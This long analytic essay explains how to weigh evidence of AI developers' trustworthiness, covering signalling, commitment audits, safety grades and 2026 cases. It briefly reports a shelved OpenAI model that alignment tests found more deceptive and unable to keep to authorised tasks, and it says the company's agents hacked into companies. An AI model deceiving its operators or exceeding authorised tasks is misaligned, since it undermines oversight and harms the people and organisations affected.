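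A developer that announces "safety is our first priority" is like the Sally who wants the better-paid job, because it wants the public's trust whether or not it deserves it. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, Wolitzky (2024) gives this as a standard case in which talk conveys no information, because the speaker always wants the same response from the listener. In less extreme cases, talk can convey rough information. The entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, also called *Cheap Talk*, explains that this information gets noisier as the speaker becomes more biased, and that listeners can do better by consulting additional experts or writing a contract.

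Some of what a developer says is worth considering, for two reasons. First, its interests sometimes coincide with the public's. A developer that tells customers its model is poor at Welsh avoids complaints and refunds, and it is unlikely to invent such a weakness. Second, people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge. The likelihood ratio for a sincere-sounding promise is therefore probably a little above 1, but not far enough above to settle whether the developer is trustworthy.

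### Why the cost has to fall on the untrustworthy

A costly signal can be more convincing, but the cost alone is not enough. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers who can't see workers' productivity could use education to identify the productive ones. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much.

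Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off taking the lower wage. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can now tell them apart, even though studying makes nobody more productive in this example. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If the employer asked for less than 1 unit, everyone would study, and a diploma wouldn't distinguish the two groups. Nor would it if education cost both groups the same, because everyone would make the same choice.

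An expensive advertising campaign about safety fails Spence's test, since a careless developer pays the same for the advertisements as a careful one. A guarantee can pass it, such as a promise to pay customers $100 million if the developer leaks their conversations. A careful developer with a 1% chance of a leak expects to pay $1 million, while a careless one with a 5% chance expects to pay $5 million. If the promise brings in $3 million of extra business, only the careful developer gains by making it. This works only if leaks come to light and the developer can afford to pay. A careless start-up that would go bankrupt before paying the full amount could still gain by making the promise.

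Spence deliberately left out people who are in the market often enough to build a reputation for accurate signals. Developers release models repeatedly, so a false statement today could damage their credibility next year if someone discovers it was false.

A 2023 brief by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divides costly signals in AI into four kinds. A company can make a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can spend money on testing facilities, submit to continuing verification, or bear a cost that it may later recover, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret. Spence's condition suggests that these signals differ considerably in strength. A public commitment is ideal if somebody notices and punishes a breach, because it then hurts only a company that breaks its word. Testing facilities cost a careless company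 as much as a careful one, so they are informative mainly because a company that ignores test results has less use for them. Continuing verification is probably the hardest to fake, since the company has to decide every year whether to continue. CSET warns that signals can be noisy, and that companies may not think about their costs as governments do.

Signals can also become less informative over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes looking beyond a signal's literal meaning to the meaning it gains from how a community uses it. When safety policies were new, perhaps 30% of trustworthy developers and 5% of untrustworthy ones would have published one. The likelihood ratio would have been 6, enough to raise an investigator's confidence that a developer was trustworthy from 50% to about 86%. Once nearly every developer has a policy, the same document raises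 that confidence by only three percentage points. If a law required every developer to publish one, and all of them obeyed, publishing would provide no evidence of trustworthiness. Such a law might still be a good idea, because people could check what the policies contained.

### What a developer leaves out

All these calculations assume that the public would hear about a failure as readily as a success. Suppose developers can commission audits in secret and publish only a pass. An untrustworthy developer has a 20% chance of passing each audit, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least one in five, while a trustworthy developer is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio for a published pass drops from 4 to about 1.5, and an investigator who starts out 50% confident that the developer is trustworthy should end up about 60% confident instead of 80%. If developers could make ten secret attempts,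 a published pass would be no stronger evidence than the safety policy.

Tests of AI models have had a similar problem. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 243 models from 42 providers and found that the leaderboard had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had itself submitted models, but their motives don't affect the arithmetic of picking the best score. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

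Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score, with no option to retract any. A developer can do the equivalent for a safety test by announcing the test beforehand, saying how many times it will run it, and promising to publish the results whatever they are. If a developer has done none of this, an investigator should at least ask how many tests it ran and who chose which ones to report.

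In theory, people should be able to infer bad results from a company's silence. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) sets out the argument, which economists call "unraveling". The company with the best results publishes them, so people infer that every silent company has worse results. The second-best company then publishes to distinguish itself from the rest, and so on until every company has disclosed.

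In practice, companies do stay silent. According to the blog, one reason is that they may not know what their audience wants to hear. A model's high score on a test of hacking ability, for example, might impress some customers but alarm a regulator. Developers may also have good reasons for secrecy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) mentions commercial secrets, personal data and systems that people could misuse. Silence is therefore a bad sign mainly when publishing would have been easy and safe, and comparable developers have published.

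The audience can also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran laboratory experiments in which some participants chose whether to reveal private information to others. These participants revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets feedback about a developer's unpublished tests, so it probably makes the same mistake.

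### Rules that hold only while they are convenient

Keeping a promise is weak evidence of trustworthiness when the developer gives up nothing by keeping it. For example, a developer that has never built a dangerous model can easily keep a promise to withhold such models. Likelihood ratios measure the strength of this kind of evidence. Suppose that in a year when a safety policy requires no sacrifice, 99% of trustworthy developers and 95% of untrustworthy ones would keep it. Ten such years, even if we generously treat them as independent evidence, would raise an investigator's estimate of the probability that a developer is trustworthy from 50% to only about 60%. Now suppose that a test result requires the developer to delay an important launch, and that 90% of trustworthy developers but only 30% of untrustworthy ones would do so. Starting again from 50%, her estimate would rise to 75% if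 the developer delayed the launch and fall to about 13% if it didn't.

A rule that has never stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do is untested, but its wording can still help the investigator predict what the company would do. The company can amend some rules alone and without notice, and others have exceptions that depend on its own judgement, such as a clause suspending the rule if a competitor goes ahead. The company will probably change or suspend rules like these when they conflict with its interests.

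The timing of a policy change is also evidence. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a policy, such as finding that a test measures the wrong thing. But a developer that relaxes a limit after learning that its new model exceeds it has done something very close to breaking the rule, even if the new wording permits the launch. Old versions of policies are worth keeping so that people can spot such changes.

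### Common kinds of evidence

Mission statements are weak evidence of trustworthiness because an untrustworthy developer can publish one as easily as a trustworthy one. More than 80 AI organisations had published principles by 2020, according to Brundage and colleagues. Published principles are still useful because the developer has conceded that they are fair standards for judging it, which saves an argument about the standards later.

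**Governance structures.** A developer may become a benefit corporation, whose directors consider the public as well as the shareholders, or give an outside board some power over releases. Brundage and colleagues think that such structures and legally binding commitments can bring a company's incentives closer to the public interest. Their value as evidence depends largely on who can enforce them. A board provides little evidence of trustworthiness if the chief executive can dismiss its members, and much more if outsiders appoint them and the board has already stopped something profitable.

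**Revenue forgone.** Choosing care over income is the evidence of goodwill that Baier's account calls for, but the investigator needs to estimate what the developer lost and what it gained. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because of its hacking abilities, but gave selected technology partners access. A decision like this can cost less than it appears to if the partners pay or the publicity is good. Governments can also make restraint more expensive. Chatham House reports that a US directive of 5 June 2026 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that keeps such limits anyway is giving up business, which is good evidence that it means to keep those particular limits but much weaker evidence about its safety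 testing.

**Legal liability.** Accepting liability voluntarily works like the guarantee against leaks, because careless companies expect to pay more. Liability that the law imposes on every developer can't distinguish one from another, but it may make them all more careful, in which case an investigator should start from a higher probability that each is trustworthy. Claims made to a regulator or in a contract usually deserve more weight than the same claims in a blog post, because a developer may face a penalty if they are lies.

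A senior safety researcher's resignation is weak evidence that a developer is untrustworthy, because researchers also leave good companies out of boredom or for more money or a better job. If 30% of trustworthy developers and 45% of untrustworthy ones lose a senior safety researcher in a given year, one resignation should lower an investigator's confidence that the developer is trustworthy only from 50% to 40%. It should count for more if the researcher gave up valuable shares to leave, or described specific conduct that others can check. If departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company, their silence should not reassure the investigator. Open complaints by current staff may mean that something is wrong or that the company lets people object, so management's response is better evidence than the complaint itself.

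**Precise claims.** Brundage, then at OpenAI, and colleagues recommend that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can find evidence. Their examples range from the fairly definite "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is too broad for anyone to show that a company broke it.

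A promise to "test our models thoroughly" becomes verifiable if the developer rewrites it as "Before each release, a named outside laboratory will spend at least 20 working days testing the model for the abilities listed here, and we will publish its report within a month." The precise version is a stronger signal even before anyone checks it, because a company that intends to skip the tests would be taking a risk by making it, but most of the benefit comes when somebody checks. However, a developer can keep a narrow promise while neglecting a danger it doesn't cover.

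Engineers in aviation and nuclear power organise this kind of checking by separating the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. The claim might be that a model can't help a novice to make a weapon, and the evidence might be that 50 novices tried and failed. The developer then has to argue that these novices, with the time and tools they had, are a fair guide to everybody else. A developer's report may contain strong evidence but almost none of this argument.

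### If nobody knows the likelihoods

The inputs to this arithmetic are guesses. Nobody has a list of trustworthy and untrustworthy developers from which to count how many in each group publish safety policies. There are few large developers, they change quickly, and experts would disagree about which ones are trustworthy. A figure such as 82% can therefore make a guess look more precise than it is. Developers also adapt to how they are judged. Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If everyone begins to reward outside audits, careless companies will look for easier auditors, and last year's likelihood ratio will be too high.

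The objection about the decimals is correct, and no one should publish a trust score calculated this way as if it were a measurement. But the method is still useful with rough ranges. An investigator may not know whether the likelihood ratio for a mission statement is 1.0 or 1.5. If she is confident that it is no higher than 1.5, though, and she starts from even odds, the statement can raise her probability that the developer is trustworthy to at most 60%. To reach 90%, she would need a combined ratio of 9. That would take 19 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the safety policy in the example, or one good audit and a little more evidence.

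This method also rules out a common form of cheating, which is to count opposite results as evidence for the same conclusion. If publishing a policy counts in a developer's favour, not publishing must count against it, and the possible results, weighted by their probability, must average to the starting estimate. In the example, the estimated chance that a developer is trustworthy rises to 53% for the 85% who publish and falls to 33% for the 15% who don't, which averages 50%. A critic breaks this rule by treating resignations as proof of trouble and their absence as proof that staff are afraid. An admirer breaks it by praising a company for publishing its test results and then for prudence when it withholds them.

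An investigator can guard against both habits by writing down her rough likelihoods before looking at the evidence and using the same ones for every developer. If she decides that an unpublished test report halves the odds that a company she dislikes is trustworthy, she has to halve the odds for a company she admires too, unless she can name a difference between the two cases that she would have accepted in advance.

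## Comparing developers' promises with their conduct

Developers' own promises often govern the most capable AI models, as laws govern medicines and aircraft. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, and includes leading developers' voluntary commitments because they currently govern those models. No inspector checks most of these promises, so journalists, researchers and investors have to. Checking them is mostly record-keeping, and it tends to go wrong when someone starts with an opinion of the company and then looks for a promise to fit it.

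### How to check a promise

An investigator should start with the promise's original wording and date, because the details often decide whether a company has broken it. In July 2023, seven companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House that applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. If a company released its best model yet and it was weaker than GPT-4, the company could fairly claim that the model was exempt under the July wording, but not under the September wording.

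An investigator should decide what would count as keeping a promise before looking at the company's conduct. For example, AI companies promised the White House that they would protect children. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that this could mean stopping a model from producing abuse images or monitoring how young children use chatbots. An investigator who waits until she has read the company's report can choose the meaning that supports the verdict she prefers.

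The investigator also needs evidence that the company didn't supply, because companies judge their own work generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share safety information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to find flaws, although it doesn't say that the scheme covers its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. Court records, regulators' files and outside testers are better sources. Former staff are too, as long as the investigator remembers that they also have interests.

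Companies often take old documents down or make them hard to find, so anyone checking a developer's promises should save a copy of each policy, compare it with the live page every few months, and note whether the company announced any changes.

Finally, the investigator should ask the same question about every company, including those that promised nothing. Counting only broken promises would reward companies for making none, even though their silence doesn't make them safer. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to develop frameworks for managing severe AI risks. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not published a framework two years later, and Mistral had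 yet to publish a full one.

### The White House commitments, company by company

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check of this kind in August 2025. It covers all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the White House's text.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Questions | Average score |
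|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, and have outsiders do so | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing | Exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Weights | Protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model | 3 | 23% |
| Flaw reports | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarks | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
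| Reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, proper uses and test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research | Study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Challenges | Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and help workers and citizens adapt | 3 | 35% |

For each question, the researchers searched only what the company itself had published up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't or if the researchers found no document. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 75.6%. All four authors settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague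 wording of the commitments.

| Company | Testing | Sharing | Weights | Flaw reports | Watermarks | Reporting | Research | Challenges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Google | 67% | 75% | 33% | 50% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 67% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 75% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
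| Amazon | 33% | 75% | 33% | 50% | 100% | 86% | 75% | 33% | 67% |
| Meta | 67% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 67% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 57% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Palantir | 0% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 43% | 50% | 33% | 47% |
| Cohere | 33% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 71% | 50% | 0% | 43% |
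| Scale AI | 33% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 43% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Adobe | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 43% | 25% | 33% | 37% |
| Inflection | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 43% | 50% | 0% | 37% |
| Stability AI | 33% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 57% | 25% | 0% | 37% |
| Apple | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 50% | 0% | 13% |

The companies scored 53% on average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger the White House listed, and only these two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

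Some of the scores are misleading. Companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks for watermarks, which is four points, as many as Apple earned on all 30 questions. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the same government consortium. The average score for weight security is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its detailed tables, because Palantir has full marks in the tables but none in the text. The figures above follow the tables.

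A more important limit is that the study scores only public evidence. Only the commitment on reporting included a promise to publish anything, so a company may have excellent security for its model weights and score 0% because it doesn't describe it. A point also doesn't prove good conduct overall. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The scores are a fair guide to which companies had given outsiders something to check by the end of 2024, but they can't show which companies kept their promises or whether signing changed what any of them did.

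### What safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest grades in July 2026. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

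| Developer | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
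| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for the risk that people lose control of AI more capable than themselves. The other three domains cover testing for dangerous abilities, current harms, and openness.

Promise-keeping is only a small part of these grades. A company can also raise its grade by doing well on safety benchmarks, writing a more detailed policy, or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. It can also do so by filling in the institute's survey, so the grades partly reward cooperation with the graders. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

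The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume official reports are truthful. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, about a third of a grade, reflects a shared view or one reviewer's unusually high grades. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too wide for one reviewer to explain. The institute's written findings are more useful than its letter grades for checking a particular promise.

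### Promises to pause

One of those findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally stop development if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported this, but it was relaying the institute's work, so it isn't independent evidence.

The Anthropic case is the best documented. The company's responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, sets out when it will strengthen its safeguards or slow down. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood it to mean that Anthropic would stop building models if it could no longer ensure they were safe. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally. In June it made a weaker statement, writing that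 if systems existed for checking other developers' conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Gizmodo called this a halfhearted commitment.

After a researcher resigned in September and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy. Citing the policy was awkward because the company had weakened it.

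A trustworthy developer could have made the February change because, if it stopped alone, less careful rivals might take the lead and the public might be no safer. An untrustworthy developer would also have changed the policy once keeping the promise looked likely to put it at a disadvantage, and would have given the same reason, so the change alone is weak evidence of which kind of developer made it. The replacement is better evidence, because a trustworthy developer would have wanted a new promise that outsiders could catch it breaking, and the conditional pause is almost impossible to break. The Future of Life Institute observes that none of the companies now endorsing a pause will move first, and that their proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

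Anthropic's statements to investors support the same conclusion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. It also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Trusting Anthropic to stop alone is therefore unwarranted.

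### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic has kept a different commitment despite losing a Pentagon contract. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

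A company that cared only about income would most likely have given in. It might have held out for a while to please its staff and customers, but the dispute has been long and expensive. The developer's refusal to give in is some of the strongest evidence in favour of any developer in 2026.

It is evidence about only two narrow limits, though. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The first answer undermines the second. If Anthropic can't find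 out how a customer used its model, neither it nor the public can know whether the customer respected its limits. Anyone who trusted Anthropic to keep its models out of such attacks was also trusting it to do something it had not promised.

### OpenAI's shelved model and dismissed researchers

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its operators intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

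OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back, as a trustworthy developer would have, but a careless one might have done the same because customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's agents had also hacked into companies that summer, so another incident would have been particularly damaging. The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but it would count for more if the model had endangered outsiders while serving customers well. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can also override its Safety Advisory Group, so this decision doesn't bind them to act the same way next time. The case for trusting OpenAI would be stronger if it published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, proved that the standard had been set beforehand, and showed that GPT-6.2 passed the same tests.

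The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers began less than two weeks later. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, citing an investigation. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

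Any company may dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and a company that wanted to silence its safety staff would describe their conduct in just these terms. The announcement is therefore almost useless as evidence about OpenAI. Several facts would help to settle the matter:

- what OpenAI's rules on contact with METR said before the dismissals
- whether METR had asked for the information and normally received it
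- whether OpenAI has dismissed staff outside the safety teams for similar disclosures
- whether it would let someone independent read the investigation

A trustworthy company would have reason to offer the last of these, with secrets removed, because the researchers have said that fear of dismissal already discourages open disagreement. Until more information is public, neither account should change an investigator's view much.

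### Google, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute faults Google DeepMind because outsiders can't tell which body inside the company could stop a release against its executives' wishes. The company has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the models it uses internally, and its chief executive has said he would support a pause if others paused too. Both trustworthy and untrustworthy companies could easily do all of this. Google returned the institute's survey, so it knows that outsiders are asking who can stop a release. A trustworthy Google could easily set itself apart by naming the person or committee with that power.

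The institute rated the written quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise their former employer. Meta also returned the survey, and its best defence is the policy. But trustworthy and untrustworthy companies would both publish a good policy. Enforcing the agreement is much better evidence of whether Meta deserves trust, because letting a damaging critic talk hurts the company.

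The same test applies to Anthropic. According to a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, the company hid non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI. A co-founder described the agreements as ambiguous, but the post cites former employees who say the clauses were explicit. If this account is right, both companies deserve criticism for the clauses and some credit for dropping them under pressure. Meta, by contrast, was still enforcing such a clause in 2026.

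xAI signed the Seoul commitments and has published a safety framework. The institute found that nothing in it connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release, so the company could exceed every limit and launch anyway without breaking its own rules. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. This doesn't prove that xAI lacks one, but the company had an easy chance to correct the record and passed it up by not returning the survey, which it had completed for earlier editions. A trustworthy firm with a good team would very probably have replied. One might have missed the deadline, so the silence counts against xAI without being decisive.

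### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

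Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include Nobel laureates, Fields medallists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the organisers' own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The number of signatories is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because few of them have seen inside the company and they were mostly judging the same public facts. Some also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

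Two of the statement's charges are well supported. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, and Mowshowitz's account of its share filing supports the claim that it is trying to build self-improving AI. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company gave the weaker policy a new version number and the change drew press coverage. People could check the charge about lobbying by comparing the bills with the amendments Anthropic asked for.

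The first argument against the statement is that Anthropic compares well with other companies. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first overall and in five of six domains, and it was the only company in the ranking to lose a Pentagon contract over limits on use. The institute's chair and president both signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the companies. Their positions are consistent, since a C+ can be the highest grade given and still be a poor one. But the overlap means that the ranking and the statement are not independent judgements, and that the people behind them agree that Anthropic's rivals did worse. An investor who read only the statement might sell shares in Anthropic and buy shares in a company with a lower grade.

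The organisers answer that Anthropic is the only one of these companies that presents itself as a safety company, so it should have to live up to that. This is a reasonable complaint about overtrust. If people believe that Anthropic would stop alone and it won't, they trust it too much, however badly its rivals behave. The label "not a safe AI company" muddles the complaint because the statement doesn't define "safe", so fair-minded people with the same information could disagree about whether the label is true.

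People also disagree about whether a company that fears this technology should build it at all. Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who posts as So8res and signed the statement, doesn't reject that argument outright. He replies that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must do "everything in your power" to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic could answer that it has called for oversight systems that would make a joint pause possible and has said it will discuss them with policymakers and competitors. Soares's standard is so high that almost any company would fail it, but applying it means examining the right conduct, which is what Anthropic spends its money and influence on between announcements.

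### When a company may change its promise

Developers should sometimes change their promises, for instance when a new danger appears that the old policy did not cover. Google DeepMind improved its promise when it added manipulation to the risks in its framework. But a revised policy may be longer and more detailed while committing the company to less, so an investigator has to compare the old and new versions clause by clause.

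A company's reason for changing a promise should be something it could not have known when it made the promise. The retreat from unilateral pauses looks poor by this standard. Competition was already fierce in 2023, when the company made the promise, so it was not a new reason to drop it. A promise to pause alone mattered only because competitors might carry on. A developer could still defend itself by showing that it had since learned something specific, for example that its closest rival was far less careful than it had thought.

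A company that announces a change months before it takes effect, rather than on launch day, gives customers, staff and regulators time to protect themselves. Slow changes are the hardest to notice. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved gradually from banning military uses of their models to seeking defence work. Someone who compared each policy with the previous one rather than the original might have seen nothing alarming.

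The company should also replace any promise it withdraws. If it gives up a promise to pause, it could instead promise to let outsiders publish their test results before each launch, or to pay a penalty if it launches after failing a test. Anthropic has offered a partial replacement by accepting evaluators inside the company. Its value will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can speak freely.

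Even a revision that fails all of these tests is not necessarily in bad faith. A company acts in bad faith if it never intended to keep the promise, or if it kept benefiting from the promise after privately deciding to abandon it. Proving either would take internal documents or testimony, and there is no such proof about the pledges to pause. A company may have sincerely made the promise in 2023 and found it too burdensome by 2026. In O'Neill's terms, that would be a failure of reliability rather than honesty. People can forgive it more easily, but they should be just as reluctant to depend on the company's next promise to act alone to its own disadvantage.

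## Using auditors and other outside judges

Most of the facts that would show whether a developer deserves trust are inside the company, in test logs, meeting minutes and unreleased models. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, and few members of the public could interpret it anyway. So anyone who wants to know whether a developer tests its models properly usually has to rely on an auditor, a regulator, a journalist or a scientist.

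This means they also have to decide whether to trust the judge. In the earlier example, passing the thorough audit raises an investigator's confidence in a developer from 50% to 80%, but only if the auditor is honest. If there is a 25% chance that the auditor passes every client, a pass raises her confidence to only 68%. If that chance is 50%, a pass raises it to only 60%.

Relying on an auditor can still be sensible, because auditors are often easier to judge than developers. An auditor examines several companies, so outsiders can compare its verdicts, and it can publish its rules and the names of its funders without revealing trade secrets. But experts disagree, so even the 43% of Americans who trust independent experts to make decisions about AI have to choose which experts to believe.

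### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layperson can't use her own opinion of the subject, so she needs evidence about the experts. Goldman lists five kinds: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

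In an invented example, two scientists disagree about whether a model that answers questions about viruses gives beginners real help in making a biological weapon. Novak, whose laboratory tested the model for its developer, says it doesn't. Osei, a university biologist, says it does. A city councillor with no scientific training has to decide whom to believe.

The councillor can't tell whether most of the technical claims are true, but she can see whether each side answers the other's objections. Suppose Osei objects that the beginners in Novak's test had only four hours with the model, and Novak never replies, while Osei answers each of Novak's objections. Goldman would count this as some evidence that Osei knows more. But he warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, since practised debaters can seem better informed than they are.

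If other experts side with Novak, their numbers count only if they are at least partly independent of him. Suppose Novak would call the model safe 60% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it weren't, so that his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3. When a colleague agrees with him, the combined ratio is:

*Novak's ratio × (chance she agrees with him if he is right ÷ chance she agrees with him if he is wrong)*

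If she would agree 80% of the time whether he was right or wrong, her support adds nothing and the combined ratio is still 3. Goldman's extreme case of this is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If she ran her own tests and would agree 80% of the time when he was right but only 40% when he was wrong, the ratio would rise to 6.

Credentials are another form of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered the methods the examiners approve of. Osei's doctorate is evidence that she understands viruses, but not that she can test a language model. Novak may know how to test a language model but not understand viruses.

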